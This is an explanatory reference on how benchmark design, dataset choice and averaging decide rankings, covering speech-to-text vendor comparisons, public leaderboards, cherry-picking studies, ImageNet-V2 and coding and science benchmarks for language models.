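Averaging ranks stops one extreme dataset from deciding the order, but it treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of twenty points. Applying AssemblyAI's method to Gladia's four datasets reverses Gladia's result, even though the transcripts and their scoring are unchanged. If tied products both get the better rank, AssemblyAI has a mean rank of 2.0 and Solaria-3 has 2.75. AssemblyAI was second or tied for second on all four datasets, while Solaria-3 was first on two, fourth on one and fifth on another.

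AssemblyAI also publishes results that do not favour it. Its new model has a slightly higher WER on clean references than its previous model and Cohere's, and it is a tenth of a point behind ElevenLabs on accented speech. AssemblyAI marks all of these as statistical ties and says it never counts a tie as a lead. It also warns that its margins of error may be too narrow, because the datasets do not record which files share a speaker or a call. Qiu measured the same clustering problem on mathematics templates.

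### Versions, recordings and rules

The two pages share several products and some dataset names, but their set-ups differ in almost every respect that affects a score, so their results can't reliably be combined.

| | Gladia's page | AssemblyAI's page |
|---|---|---|
| Gladia product | Solaria-3 and Solaria-1 | Solaria-1 |
| AssemblyAI product | Universal-3, by the look of its scores | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 and Universal-3.5 Pro |
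| Time of the tests | Data as of March 2026 | English tests of rivals August to September 2026, new AssemblyAI model November 2026 |
| English recordings | Phone calls, parliament, earnings calls, Gladia's customers | Audiobooks, read sentences, news, meetings, podcasts, medical talk, noisy speech, webinars and others |
| Normaliser | Gladia's own, which extends Whisper's to more languages | Whisper's |
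| Headline | Mean WER over four datasets | Mean rank over eight kinds of test |

Gladia published results for its Solaria-3 model months before AssemblyAI ran its tests. AssemblyAI tested Solaria-1 instead, possibly because it tests one model per company, through the company's public service with default settings. Gladia labels most of its AssemblyAI results with only the company's name, but where it breaks an average down by language, the figures match the row for Universal-3. That model is two generations older than the one AssemblyAI put forward in November. Neither page compares Solaria-3 with AssemblyAI-STT-3.7.

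The four scores for Gladia's older model, Solaria-1, average 14.0 on Gladia's page, so with that model Gladia would have finished just behind AssemblyAI on its own benchmark.

Both companies tested the full recordings of Earnings22, or at least a dataset under that name. On Gladia's page, Solaria-1 has a WER of 11.8 percent and Deepgram's Nova-3 has 14.5. On AssemblyAI's page, Solaria-1 has 15.3 and Nova-3 has 14.5. Solaria-1 is ahead of Nova-3 by 2.7 points in Gladia's test and behind by 0.8 in AssemblyAI's. Different normalisers or changes to Gladia's service between the two tests could partly explain this, or the companies may not have scored exactly the same files.

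Sometimes the vendor's own product also gets help that the others don't. In its report on live transcription, AssemblyAI measured how often each system got names, addresses and numbers wrong in simulated customer calls. For each call, it gave its new models a list of up to 50 words, including the names and terms the caller would say, taken from the reference transcript, while rivals ran on default settings. AssemblyAI's new models got 11.1 and 11.3 percent of the names, addresses and numbers wrong, compared with 15.2 percent for the best rival.

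Some customers have such lists, for example of their own products and staff, so the feature is useful, but a list drawn from the answer key is a best case. The list cut the share of names that one of the new models got wrong by 42 percent. AssemblyAI discloses all of this under the table, and its previous live model, which ran without a list, still beat every rival with 13.6 percent.

AssemblyAI left out of its comparison companies whose terms of service forbid customers from publishing competitive benchmarks, so a buyer cannot tell how their products would have ranked.

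### Public leaderboards and their answer keys

Several organisations whose main business is not speech-to-text have run their own tests. The best known is Hugging Face's Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods. By March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems, 74 of them open, and ranked them separately on short English clips, long English recordings and five other European languages.

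The three lists rank the systems differently. Cohere's Transcribe, an open model, was first on short clips with an average WER of 5.42 percent, but fifth on long recordings. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 was seventh on short clips with 5.83 percent and first on the other two lists. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro was outside the top ten on short clips and second on the other two. The first and tenth systems on short clips were only 0.63 percentage points apart.

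Gaps that small are within the range of errors in the reference transcripts. For *AA-WER v2.0* (February 2026), Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI products, corrected the VoxPopuli and Earnings22 references by hand. The corrections alone lowered the average WER of the models it tests by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. The company dropped a third dataset, of meetings, because the transcripts had too many errors to fix. A result on VoxPopuli therefore means little unless the tester says which version of the transcripts it used.

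Errors in a public answer key also show which models have adapted to it. Hume AI, which sells voice AI, used four checks to look for such adaptation in 11 open models, as described in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers first looked for errors in the reference transcripts and checked whether a model repeated them. They then silenced a number or a name in the recording to see if the model wrote it down anyway. The third check concerned spelling. VoxPopuli's transcripts use "Mr" and those of LibriSpeech, a dataset of audiobooks, use "Mister", so a model that switches spelling to suit the dataset has recognised where the recording comes from. In the last check, a synthetic voice read the same sentence twice, once imitating the original speaker and once in a generic voice. If the model makes the mistake only with the imitated voice, it has tied the mistake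 to the sound of the benchmark.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found that the six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4 and 5.8 percent, were also the six that most often repeated the mistakes in its reference transcripts, in 18 to 30 percent of cases. The other models had a WER of at least 6.5 percent and repeated the mistakes in 10 percent of cases or fewer. The mistakes affect about 3 percent of the words in the transcripts, so a model that repeats 30 percent of them lowers its WER by roughly 0.9 points, and one that repeats 10 percent lowers it by 0.3. Copying could therefore account for much of the difference between the two groups.

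One VoxPopuli recording begins with an audible "Thank you, Mr President" that the official transcript omits. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, reports that six of the 11 models omitted the phrase too. All 11 included it when a generic synthetic voice read the sentence, so they can evidently recognize the words. The researchers also found that the models mostly transcribe faithfully outside the benchmark. Their low error rates on VoxPopuli exaggerate how good they are, but their tendency to reproduce the transcript's omissions does little harm elsewhere.

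The researchers do not know how the models learned this behavior. It was no stronger for speakers who also appear in the training portion of VoxPopuli, so simple overlap between training and test data does not explain it. They tested only open models, so the results do not show whether Gladia's or AssemblyAI's products do the same. The leaderboard now has a tab that reports two of the checks for every model.

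### Recordings that the vendors cannot train on

In May 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added private test sets. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) lists 11 of them, about 30 hours in all, from the speech-data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. They contain read and conversational English in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. The leaderboard shows averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, so that developers cannot target any one of them.

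The overall private average counts the two suppliers equally, although DataoceanAI contributed about 20 hours and Appen about 10. A reader of the announcement objected that both companies also sell training data to makers of speech software, so a customer might have trained on very similar recordings. Hugging Face agreed with the concern. It has asked the suppliers not to sell the private sets and leaves them out of the default ranking, though users can switch them on and see how the order changes.

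The hidden sets offer some support for Gladia. Gladia reports that Solaria-3 came second on the private conversational sets with 14.18 percent, behind Alibaba's open model Qwen3-ASR-1.7B with 13.9 percent. No AssemblyAI model is in the top six that Gladia lists, and Gladia could not have tuned Solaria-3 to these recordings. The result is consistent with Solaria-3's lead on Switchboard, but the top six were within 0.72 points of each other.

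Artificial Analysis has a private test set, AA-AgentTalk, in which people read aloud the kinds of things customers say to automated phone agents. It makes up half of the company's index, and the corrected VoxPopuli and Earnings22 make up a quarter each. In February 2026 ElevenLabs Scribe v2 led the index with 2.3 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 2.9. Scribe v2 was first on AgentTalk and Earnings22, and Gemini 3 Pro was first on VoxPopuli. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro was second on AgentTalk. AgentTalk has 469 recordings, but a quarter of the index depends on the six calls in the Earnings22 portion. AgentTalk is also meant to represent speech to phone agents, but its speakers read from a script.

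AssemblyAI's report on live transcription reprints outside rankings like this one, including those in which it doesn't lead. On 20 November 2026 its new live model was 11th of 54 on Artificial Analysis' list for live systems. In a second list, Cekura, which sells software for testing voice agents, ranked the previous live model first of 19 on short, clean clips, with 1.77 percent, and 14th on real phone calls, with 4.50 percent. The calls are a small sample, eight recordings from four conversations, but they are the closest test on the list to call-centre audio.

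### Four kinds of difficult speech

Hume's benchmark also ranks transcription products. Ayllon and colleagues ran 40 systems on four private sets of English recordings, covering accented speech, emotional speech, speech over noise or music, and ordinary conversation between two people. At least three people checked each reference transcript. Hume averages the four word error rates with equal weight. ElevenLabs Scribe had the lowest average, 6.72 percent, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest among open models, 7.43 percent.

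Scribe was first on three of the four sets. On conversation, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B led with an error rate of 6.45 percent, followed by Google's Chirp 3 with 7.05 and Scribe with 7.32. The conversation set is 15.4 hours long and the other three total about two and a half hours, but each set counts for a quarter of the average. Based on the published averages, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would overtake Scribe if conversation had more than about 59 percent of the weight. Weighting by hours would give conversation around 86 percent.

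Averaging within a test set can hide as much as averaging across sets. The top ten systems had a WER between 2.6 and 4.0 percent on speech over music, but between 12.5 and 19.5 percent on speech over noise such as crowds and traffic. A single score for "background audio" would depend mainly on what share of the clips had music.

Accents showed the largest differences between products. Every system that the researchers singled out made more errors on non-native speakers of English than on native ones, but the gap was 2.15 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe and 8.04 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. A test with only native speakers would not have shown one of AssemblyAI's main weaknesses at the time. AssemblyAI's own page from November has results for native French, Indian and Spanish speakers, and its newer model is level with ElevenLabs on those. The newer model may have closed the gap,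 or the two companies may have recorded different people. The accented set in Hume's benchmark has only ten clips for each of 23 accents, and an AI model assigned the accent labels before people reviewed them.

AppTek, a speech technology company, built a much larger test of accents. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) hired 156 people to act out unscripted calls between customers and agents in 14 accents of English. The recordings contain 128.6 hours of speech, and professional transcribers wrote the reference transcripts without an automatic draft. The table gives the WER of four of the 12 open models tested.

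| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | IBM Granite 2B | OpenAI Whisper large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| General American | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Indian | 10.3 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| Singaporean | 10.9 | 14.3 | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| Scottish | 11.1 | 13.2 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| Mean of all 14 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 15.0 |

Every model in the table had an error rate two to three times as high on the Scottish and Singaporean calls as on the Australian ones. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B still had the lowest WER on 13 of the 14 accents, so a tester who had recorded only Americans would have picked the same winner. The exception was Indian English, where four other models did better. The choice of accent had more effect on the ranking of the other models. Granite beat Whisper by 2 points on General American speech and lost to it by almost 7 on Indian speech.

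Each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, so part of the difference between accents may come from the particular people AppTek hired. The calls are acted, mostly from quiet homes, and real customers are likely to be harder to understand. The test did not include commercial products.

How testers split the recordings mattered even more than the accents. Most of these models work on short stretches of audio, so a ten-minute call has to be divided into pieces. When people marked the pieces by hand, Whisper large v3 had a mean WER of 10.7 percent and Granite 2B had 10.8 percent. With a common automatic tool, Whisper had 15.0 percent and Granite 13.1 percent. With fixed 30-second blocks, Whisper had 42.9 percent and Granite 14.0 percent. The speakers, words and scoring rules were the same each time.

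## How the choice of datasets decides the winner, and when the order survives

Gladia led its own comparison only because it included the Switchboard dataset. Nothing suggests that Gladia searched for a dataset that would put it first, but a company could do that, and researchers have measured how well it works by trying every possible choice of datasets.

### Every subset of thirteen datasets

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods for predicting the next values in a series of measurements, such as monthly tourist numbers or daily road traffic. Researchers had previously presented many of these methods as the best available. Seven are classical statistical methods, including exponential smoothing (ETS), and six are neural networks, including NHITS, Informer and TCN. The test data came from public collections that forecasting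 papers commonly use. Roque and colleagues count 13 datasets, but their list has 14 entries, several of which are monthly, quarterly and yearly parts of the same collection.

The researchers' error measure divides the gap between forecast and actual value by the average size of the two, then averages the results. A forecast of 120 for an actual value of 100 has an error of 20/110, or about 18 percent. For each method, they searched the possible subsets of a given size for those on which the method ranked highest. Thirteen datasets give 286 subsets of three, 715 subsets of four and 1,716 subsets of six.

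| Datasets reported | Possible subsets | Methods that can come first | Methods that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 715 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | 1,716 | about 4 of 13 | 77% (10 of 13) |

The paper doesn't give a percentage for first place with six datasets. The "about 4" comes from its statement that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of a false winner by roughly 40 percent. Papers introducing new forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets.

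Informer and TCN gain the most from a careful choice of datasets. On single datasets, each ranked anywhere from first to last. Informer can come first on as many as five chosen datasets and TCN on as many as six. In those selections, both beat NHITS, which ties with ETS for the best median rank over the whole collection. ETS ranked more consistently than NHITS, although it came twelfth on one dataset.

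These percentages measure what someone could achieve by deliberately cherry-picking datasets. A method counts as a possible winner if it comes first on just one of the 715 subsets of four datasets, so the experiment does not show how often an honest researcher who chose four datasets without looking at the results would pick the wrong method. The possible winners also include some methods that should win.

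Roque and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how the number of datasets biases forecasting results, so theirs is probably the first to measure the effect in that field. The general problem was already familiar. In 2018, the curators of a well-known archive showed how much the choice of datasets can affect a comparison, and in 2021 Dehghani and colleagues named the problem the "benchmark lottery".

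### A worthless method that won on twenty datasets

The UCR archive is a collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or hand movements. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), its curators Dau, Bagnall and colleagues included a mock report, with real numbers, about a new method called FQT. FQT had a lower error rate than the standard baseline on all 20 datasets in the report, and on one of them it cut the error from 14.8 to 8.0 percent.

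FQT ("First Quarter Truncation") discards the first quarter of every series and then runs the baseline unchanged. On the 85 datasets then in the archive, FQT beat the baseline by at least one point on 19 and lost or drew on the other 66. On a dataset of medical images, its accuracy was 23 points lower. A random draw of 20 datasets would have included four or five of those wins on average.

A reader of the mock report could not discover this. Dau and colleagues stress that many researchers who report on only part of the archive may have an innocent reason, such as a method too slow for the large datasets, and they praise those who state it. From about 2006 to 2011, they gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset, but some still reported on a subset.

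### Correcting for chosen datasets

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) worked out how selection distorts the usual statistical test and how a second tester can catch it. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the reported one if the new product had no real advantage. By convention, a p-value of 5 percent or less counts as significant.

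Suppose that a new product is no better than the old one on average, and that its advantage varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 1. Any single dataset then has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant advantage. But a company that can choose its dataset from N candidates will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.95ᴺ

which is 49 percent for 13 candidates and 97 percent for 66.

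Making companies report more datasets does not help if they can still choose which ones. With n datasets, the average advantage must exceed 1.645/√n standard deviations to be significant, so the threshold falls as n grows. But the best third of a large collection averages about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the collection's size. A company that reports its best 10 datasets out of 30 needs an average advantage of 0.52 and gets about 1.1. If it reports its best 100 out of 300, it needs only 0.16 and still gets about 1.1. Komiyama and Maehara prove that this selection produces a significant advantage for any reported share below half, given enough datasets.

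One remedy is to assume that the company reported only its n best results from the N datasets it could have chosen. A reader can simulate a product with no advantage on all N datasets, average its n best results, and repeat this thousands of times. The corrected p-value is the share of simulated averages at least as high as the reported one. This prevents selection from producing false claims more often than the chosen threshold allows, but the reader has to know N, which companies rarely disclose. The correction is also harsh on honest companies, since one that picked 10 of 30 datasets at random would need an average advantage of about 1.45 standard deviations, nearly three times the ordinary test's threshold.

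Komiyama and Maehara therefore prefer an inspector, who draws a fresh random sample of datasets after the company has published and runs the same comparison. The inspector then calculates

Z = (company's average advantage − inspector's average advantage) / √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of datasets that the company and the inspector used. If Z is above 1.645, the inspector concludes that the company's datasets were a biased selection. The company must also show more than some minimum advantage, because a small sample cannot separate a slight bias from chance.

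In a test on 66 public datasets, gradient-boosted trees did better on average than logistic regression, another standard method. A hypothetical reporter who wanted to promote logistic regression picked the five datasets that favoured it most and got a p-value of 0.0026, which most readers would take as strong evidence. That p-value corresponds to an average advantage of about 1.25 standard deviations. Inspectors who ran the comparison on five datasets of their own would flag the reporter's result unless they found an average advantage for logistic regression above about 0.2 standard deviations. They flagged it in 959 of 1,000 trials.

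The method assumes that the inspector can run both products, which some vendors' terms of service forbid. It also needs a pool of datasets to draw from, and if they all come from one source, the inspector's random sample will be as narrow as the vendor's selection and will give the same result. At this threshold, an inspector will wrongly flag about one honest company in twenty.

### Three checks on a winning average

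Readers can do some checks without running anything if the results for each dataset are public. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that the phrase "state of the art" implies more than a higher average. At six large AI conferences in 2025, between 20 and 41 percent of accepted papers used the phrase or a variant in the abstract. Oh proposes three checks, all based on the winner's lead over the loser on each dataset.

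The win rate is the share of datasets on which the winner is ahead, and Oh wants it to be above 60 percent. The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads, and should be above 0.2. The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would reverse the order, and should be above 20 percent.

If product A's leads over product B on five datasets are +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1, its average lead is 1.2 points. Its effect size is 1.2/4.9, or 0.24, which passes the effect-size check. But A wins on only one of the five datasets, and removing that one puts B ahead, so A fails the win-rate and breakdown checks. Gladia's lead over AssemblyAI also fails the win-rate check, because Gladia wins on only two of four datasets. It passes the breakdown check only because removing one dataset of four already removes 25 percent of them, so no comparison on four datasets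 can fail that check.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair of the top 20 models on most of them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model with the better average failed. HELM MMLU is the exam-style benchmark MMLU as run by HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford. LiveBench is a language-model test whose makers regularly replace the questions, and TSFM-Bench covers forecasting.

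| Leaderboard | Datasets or subjects | Fails effect size | Fails win rate | Fails breakdown point | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR Leaderboard (speech) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

The figures in the last column are higher because a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of three checks, and the cut-offs are partly subjective. But lowering the win-rate requirement to 50 percent reduces the share of fragile pairs only to 35 percent for HELM MMLU and 36 percent for LiveBench, and leaves it at 46 percent for the speech leaderboard.

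Failures are most common among the top models, where companies most want to claim a win. On HELM MMLU, 53 percent of the pairs among the top ten models fail at least one check. Among the top 60, only 20 percent do, because most of those pairs match a strong model with a clearly weaker one. Testing on more subjects does not help. Among the top 20, 30 percent of the pairs failed when Oh sampled only 7 of the 57 subjects, and 39 percent failed with all of them.

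The forecasting rows use the same 14 models and datasets and differ only in the error measure. Squaring the errors gives a few datasets with very large errors more influence on the average, and another 13 percent of the pairs become fragile.

If all the datasets in a benchmark measure roughly the same skill, the average is a good estimate of that skill, and adding another similar dataset will seldom change the ranking. When the datasets measure different skills, the average depends on which ones are included. Oh gives the example of TabArena, a benchmark for predictions from tabular data, where tree-based methods win on some kinds of table and neural networks on others. The method with the best average may be the wrong choice for a particular buyer's tables. Somebody who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its overall MMLU score runs the same risk.

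Oh accepts that an average is often good enough for choosing a model, and objects only to the larger claim. The checks also don't show why a winner fails them. A low win rate may mean that the winner is barely better, or that no product could be best at every task in the benchmark.

### Scores that fall while the order holds

The strongest evidence that rankings can survive a change of data comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that for years was the main benchmark for image recognition. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images, known as ImageNet-V2. They repeated the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying crowd workers to check the labels under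 the original instructions.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on a new test set built to resemble the original. Every model did worse on the new set, most by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. The researchers estimated that the drop equaled about five years of progress.

| Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Original rank | New rank |
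|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relation well: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. Since the slope is above 1, better models generally lost a little less. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they filled the new test set with only the easiest of their candidate images, they got almost exactly the original scores, so how crowd workers filtered the photographs was enough to change every model's accuracy by more than ten points. If the cause had been researchers gradually fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most.

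A lower score on new data therefore does not by itself make a comparison unsound. The leading product stays ahead if its extra loss, compared with the other product's, is smaller than its lead. PNASNet led ResNet-152 by 4.6 points on the original test, and its score fell 0.6 points less on the new one, so its lead grew to 5.2. The invented vendor A, from the start of this reference, led B by 2 points on easy cases. When half the cases were hard, A lost 19 points and B lost 8, so B moved ahead.

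Even when models rank in the same order on two test sets, scores from studies that used different sets are not comparable. ResNet-152's 78.3 percent on the original images is six points above PNASNet's 72.2 percent on the new ones, although PNASNet does better on both tests.

### How often models keep their order

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They compared each model's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on data from a different source. They stretched the accuracy scale near 0 and 100 percent, where an extra point is harder to gain, and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line.

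Across 219 models, the R² between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 0.996. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years and on the region where each model did worst. The type of model, the amount of training data and the length of training made little difference to the correlation. The speech results for regional accents partly fit this pattern, since Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate on 13 of AppTek's 14 accents.

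The top ranks can change even when R² is 0.996. The ImageNet models ranged from about 20 to over 80 percent accuracy, and a line can fit such a wide range almost perfectly even if models with similar accuracy swap places. NASNet moved from fourth to first on a difference of 0.4 points, and vendors competing for first place are usually that close.

Most of the models that Miller and colleagues tested had also trained on the same data, which competing commercial products generally have not. In one test, models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. The line relating scores at the old locations to scores at the new ones was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained only on the camera pictures, so two models with equal scores at the old locations could score quite differently at the new ones. Similarly, DiT was ahead of SigLIP 2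 only on the scanned tobacco documents, which DiT had trained on and SigLIP 2 had not.

The clearest exception was a test on slides of breast cancer tissue. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new hospital. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

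### Where the line bends back

Models can also rely on a spurious correlation, a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes X-rays of collapsed lungs in which many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learns to look for the tube will score well on such images but miss untreated patients. Among models that do this, one that uses the tube more skilfully would do worse on untreated patients.

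Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the reassuring correlations come partly from the choice of benchmarks. They derive that new data can expose a model's reliance on such a clue only if the clue's link to the right answer changes in a way that harms the model, and that the strong positive correlation then disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the correlation, so on their account those datasets cannot test for the problem. If they are right, the evidence that rankings survive is also subject to a selection effect.

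Wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relationship between accuracy on old and new data, so that models that are more accurate on the old data tend to be less accurate on the new data (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy on the wrong line*).

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later found reversals within datasets that show none overall, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used a search program to look for a large subset of the new examples on which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse. They used some of the models to find the subset and others to check it.

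| New test data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

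The correlation between old and new accuracy was +0.86 on all the chest X-rays together, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The models that looked best overall did so because of their results on the other 16,433 images. Hard cases alone do not explain the reversal, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation.

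Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The table does not support a claim that strong, because the researchers count any correlation of −0.3 or lower as reversed. A correlation of −0.3 is only a modest tendency for better models to do worse, and the best model need not come last.

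The search is also a kind of cherry-picking, since the program chose the 55,000 images because they reverse the order. The reversal held for other models too, so it is not an accident of the models used in the search, but both steps used the same images. The study shows that large groups of patients can exist for whom the overall ranking is reversed. It does not show that a particular hospital's patients will resemble such a group, and the group is hard to describe. The selected images differed from the full set in sex, race and some conditions, but often only slightly. For example, 68 percent of them had one category of pleural finding, compared with 61 percent of the full set.

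General-purpose models that match images with text, which the researchers had not trained on any of this data, kept a positive correlation on the selected subsets in every task reported, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as proof that such models are robust, because either the old and new images were both unfamiliar to the models, or both were already in their training data, since many of these datasets are public.

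## Language models compared on coding tests and on real work

Public test data is a bigger problem for language models than for image models, because companies train language models on much of the public internet. That includes the code behind all 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, nearly half of which come from a single project. Soon after the test's release in August 2024, its scores became a standard part of announcements of new models.

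### How a task works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python software projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that somebody posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and that the project's programmers later resolved.

A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix, and has to change the code. It gets credit only if the changed code passes all of a set of automated tests, which the model doesn't see. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

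Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

The software developer Simon Willison counted the tasks from each project in the test. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 231, or 46 percent. SymPy, which does algebra, supplies 75, and Sphinx, which produces documentation, supplies 44, so three projects make up 70 percent of the test. Flask, another popular website toolkit, supplies one task, so a model that can't work on Flask loses 0.2 percentage points.

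The test contains no Java or C++, no company's private code and no task that asks for a program from scratch. Qiu found that differences between the twelve projects account for little of the variation in scores, but all twelve are well-known public Python projects, so this doesn't show how models would score on the missing kinds of work. The SWE-bench team has since released tests that fill some of these gaps, including SWE-bench Multilingual, with 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, and ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs.

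### 477 tasks against 500

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported that the new model scored 74.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models on this test, but readers who compared the two announcements saw a 0.4-point lead for GPT-5.

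Anthropic used all 500 tasks and OpenAI used 477. GPT-5's score of 74.9 percent amounts to 357.3 solved tasks (the fraction suggests an average over several runs). If the 23 missing tasks are counted as failures, its score is 71.5 percent, but GPT-5 might have solved some of them.

| Omitted tasks that GPT-5 would have solved | GPT-5 on all 500 | Lead over Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | −3.0 |
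| 15 | 74.5 | 0 |
| 17 (its success rate on the other tasks) | 74.9 | +0.4 |
| All 23 | 76.1 | +1.6 |

Opus 4.1 was ahead on the 477 shared tasks if it solved 15 or fewer of the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI said it left out these 23 tasks because their correct solutions did not pass reliably on its computers. It disclosed the omission under the results and listed every task. Other testers had the same trouble. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 tasks, typically because a test needs network access or software versions are no longer compatible, and Anthropic left out 11 when it tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later got all 500 to run. Such faults have no obvious connection with how hard a task is, so 71.5 percent is a worst case and probably too low.

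The omission changed the test mix slightly. Seven of the 23 omitted tasks come from the charting library Matplotlib and only two from Django, so Django's share of the test rose from 46 to 48 percent.

Even on identical tasks, a lead of 0.4 points would mean little, because it is only two tasks out of 500, and a score near 75 percent on that many tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The two companies also ran their models differently. OpenAI used a high reasoning setting and a short prompt that told GPT-5 to verify its solutions thoroughly, while Anthropic turned extended reasoning off and gave Opus 4.1 two simple tools. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of language models, put GPT-5 first on the benchmark by 3.8 points. But the previous leader on its list was Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than Opus 4.1, so this result does not settle whether GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 is better either.

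### Accurate scores and the choice of which to print

To check whether companies exaggerate their scores, Epoch AI ran eight models from eight companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and compared the results with the published scores.

None of the eight scores differed significantly from Epoch's. OpenAI reported 85.7 percent for GPT-5 and Epoch measured 84.5, while Anthropic reported 74.9 percent for Opus 4.1 and Epoch measured 73.2. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch's by the most, 2.8 points. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. The seven self-reported scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's, which could easily be chance.

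Epoch's own results have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so the check would catch an exaggeration of seven points but not one of two. The check also covers only one benchmark and the best model from each company. In an earlier case, Anthropic reported a score of 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured 55 percent over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to test settings, which companies often don't publish in enough detail to trace the cause.

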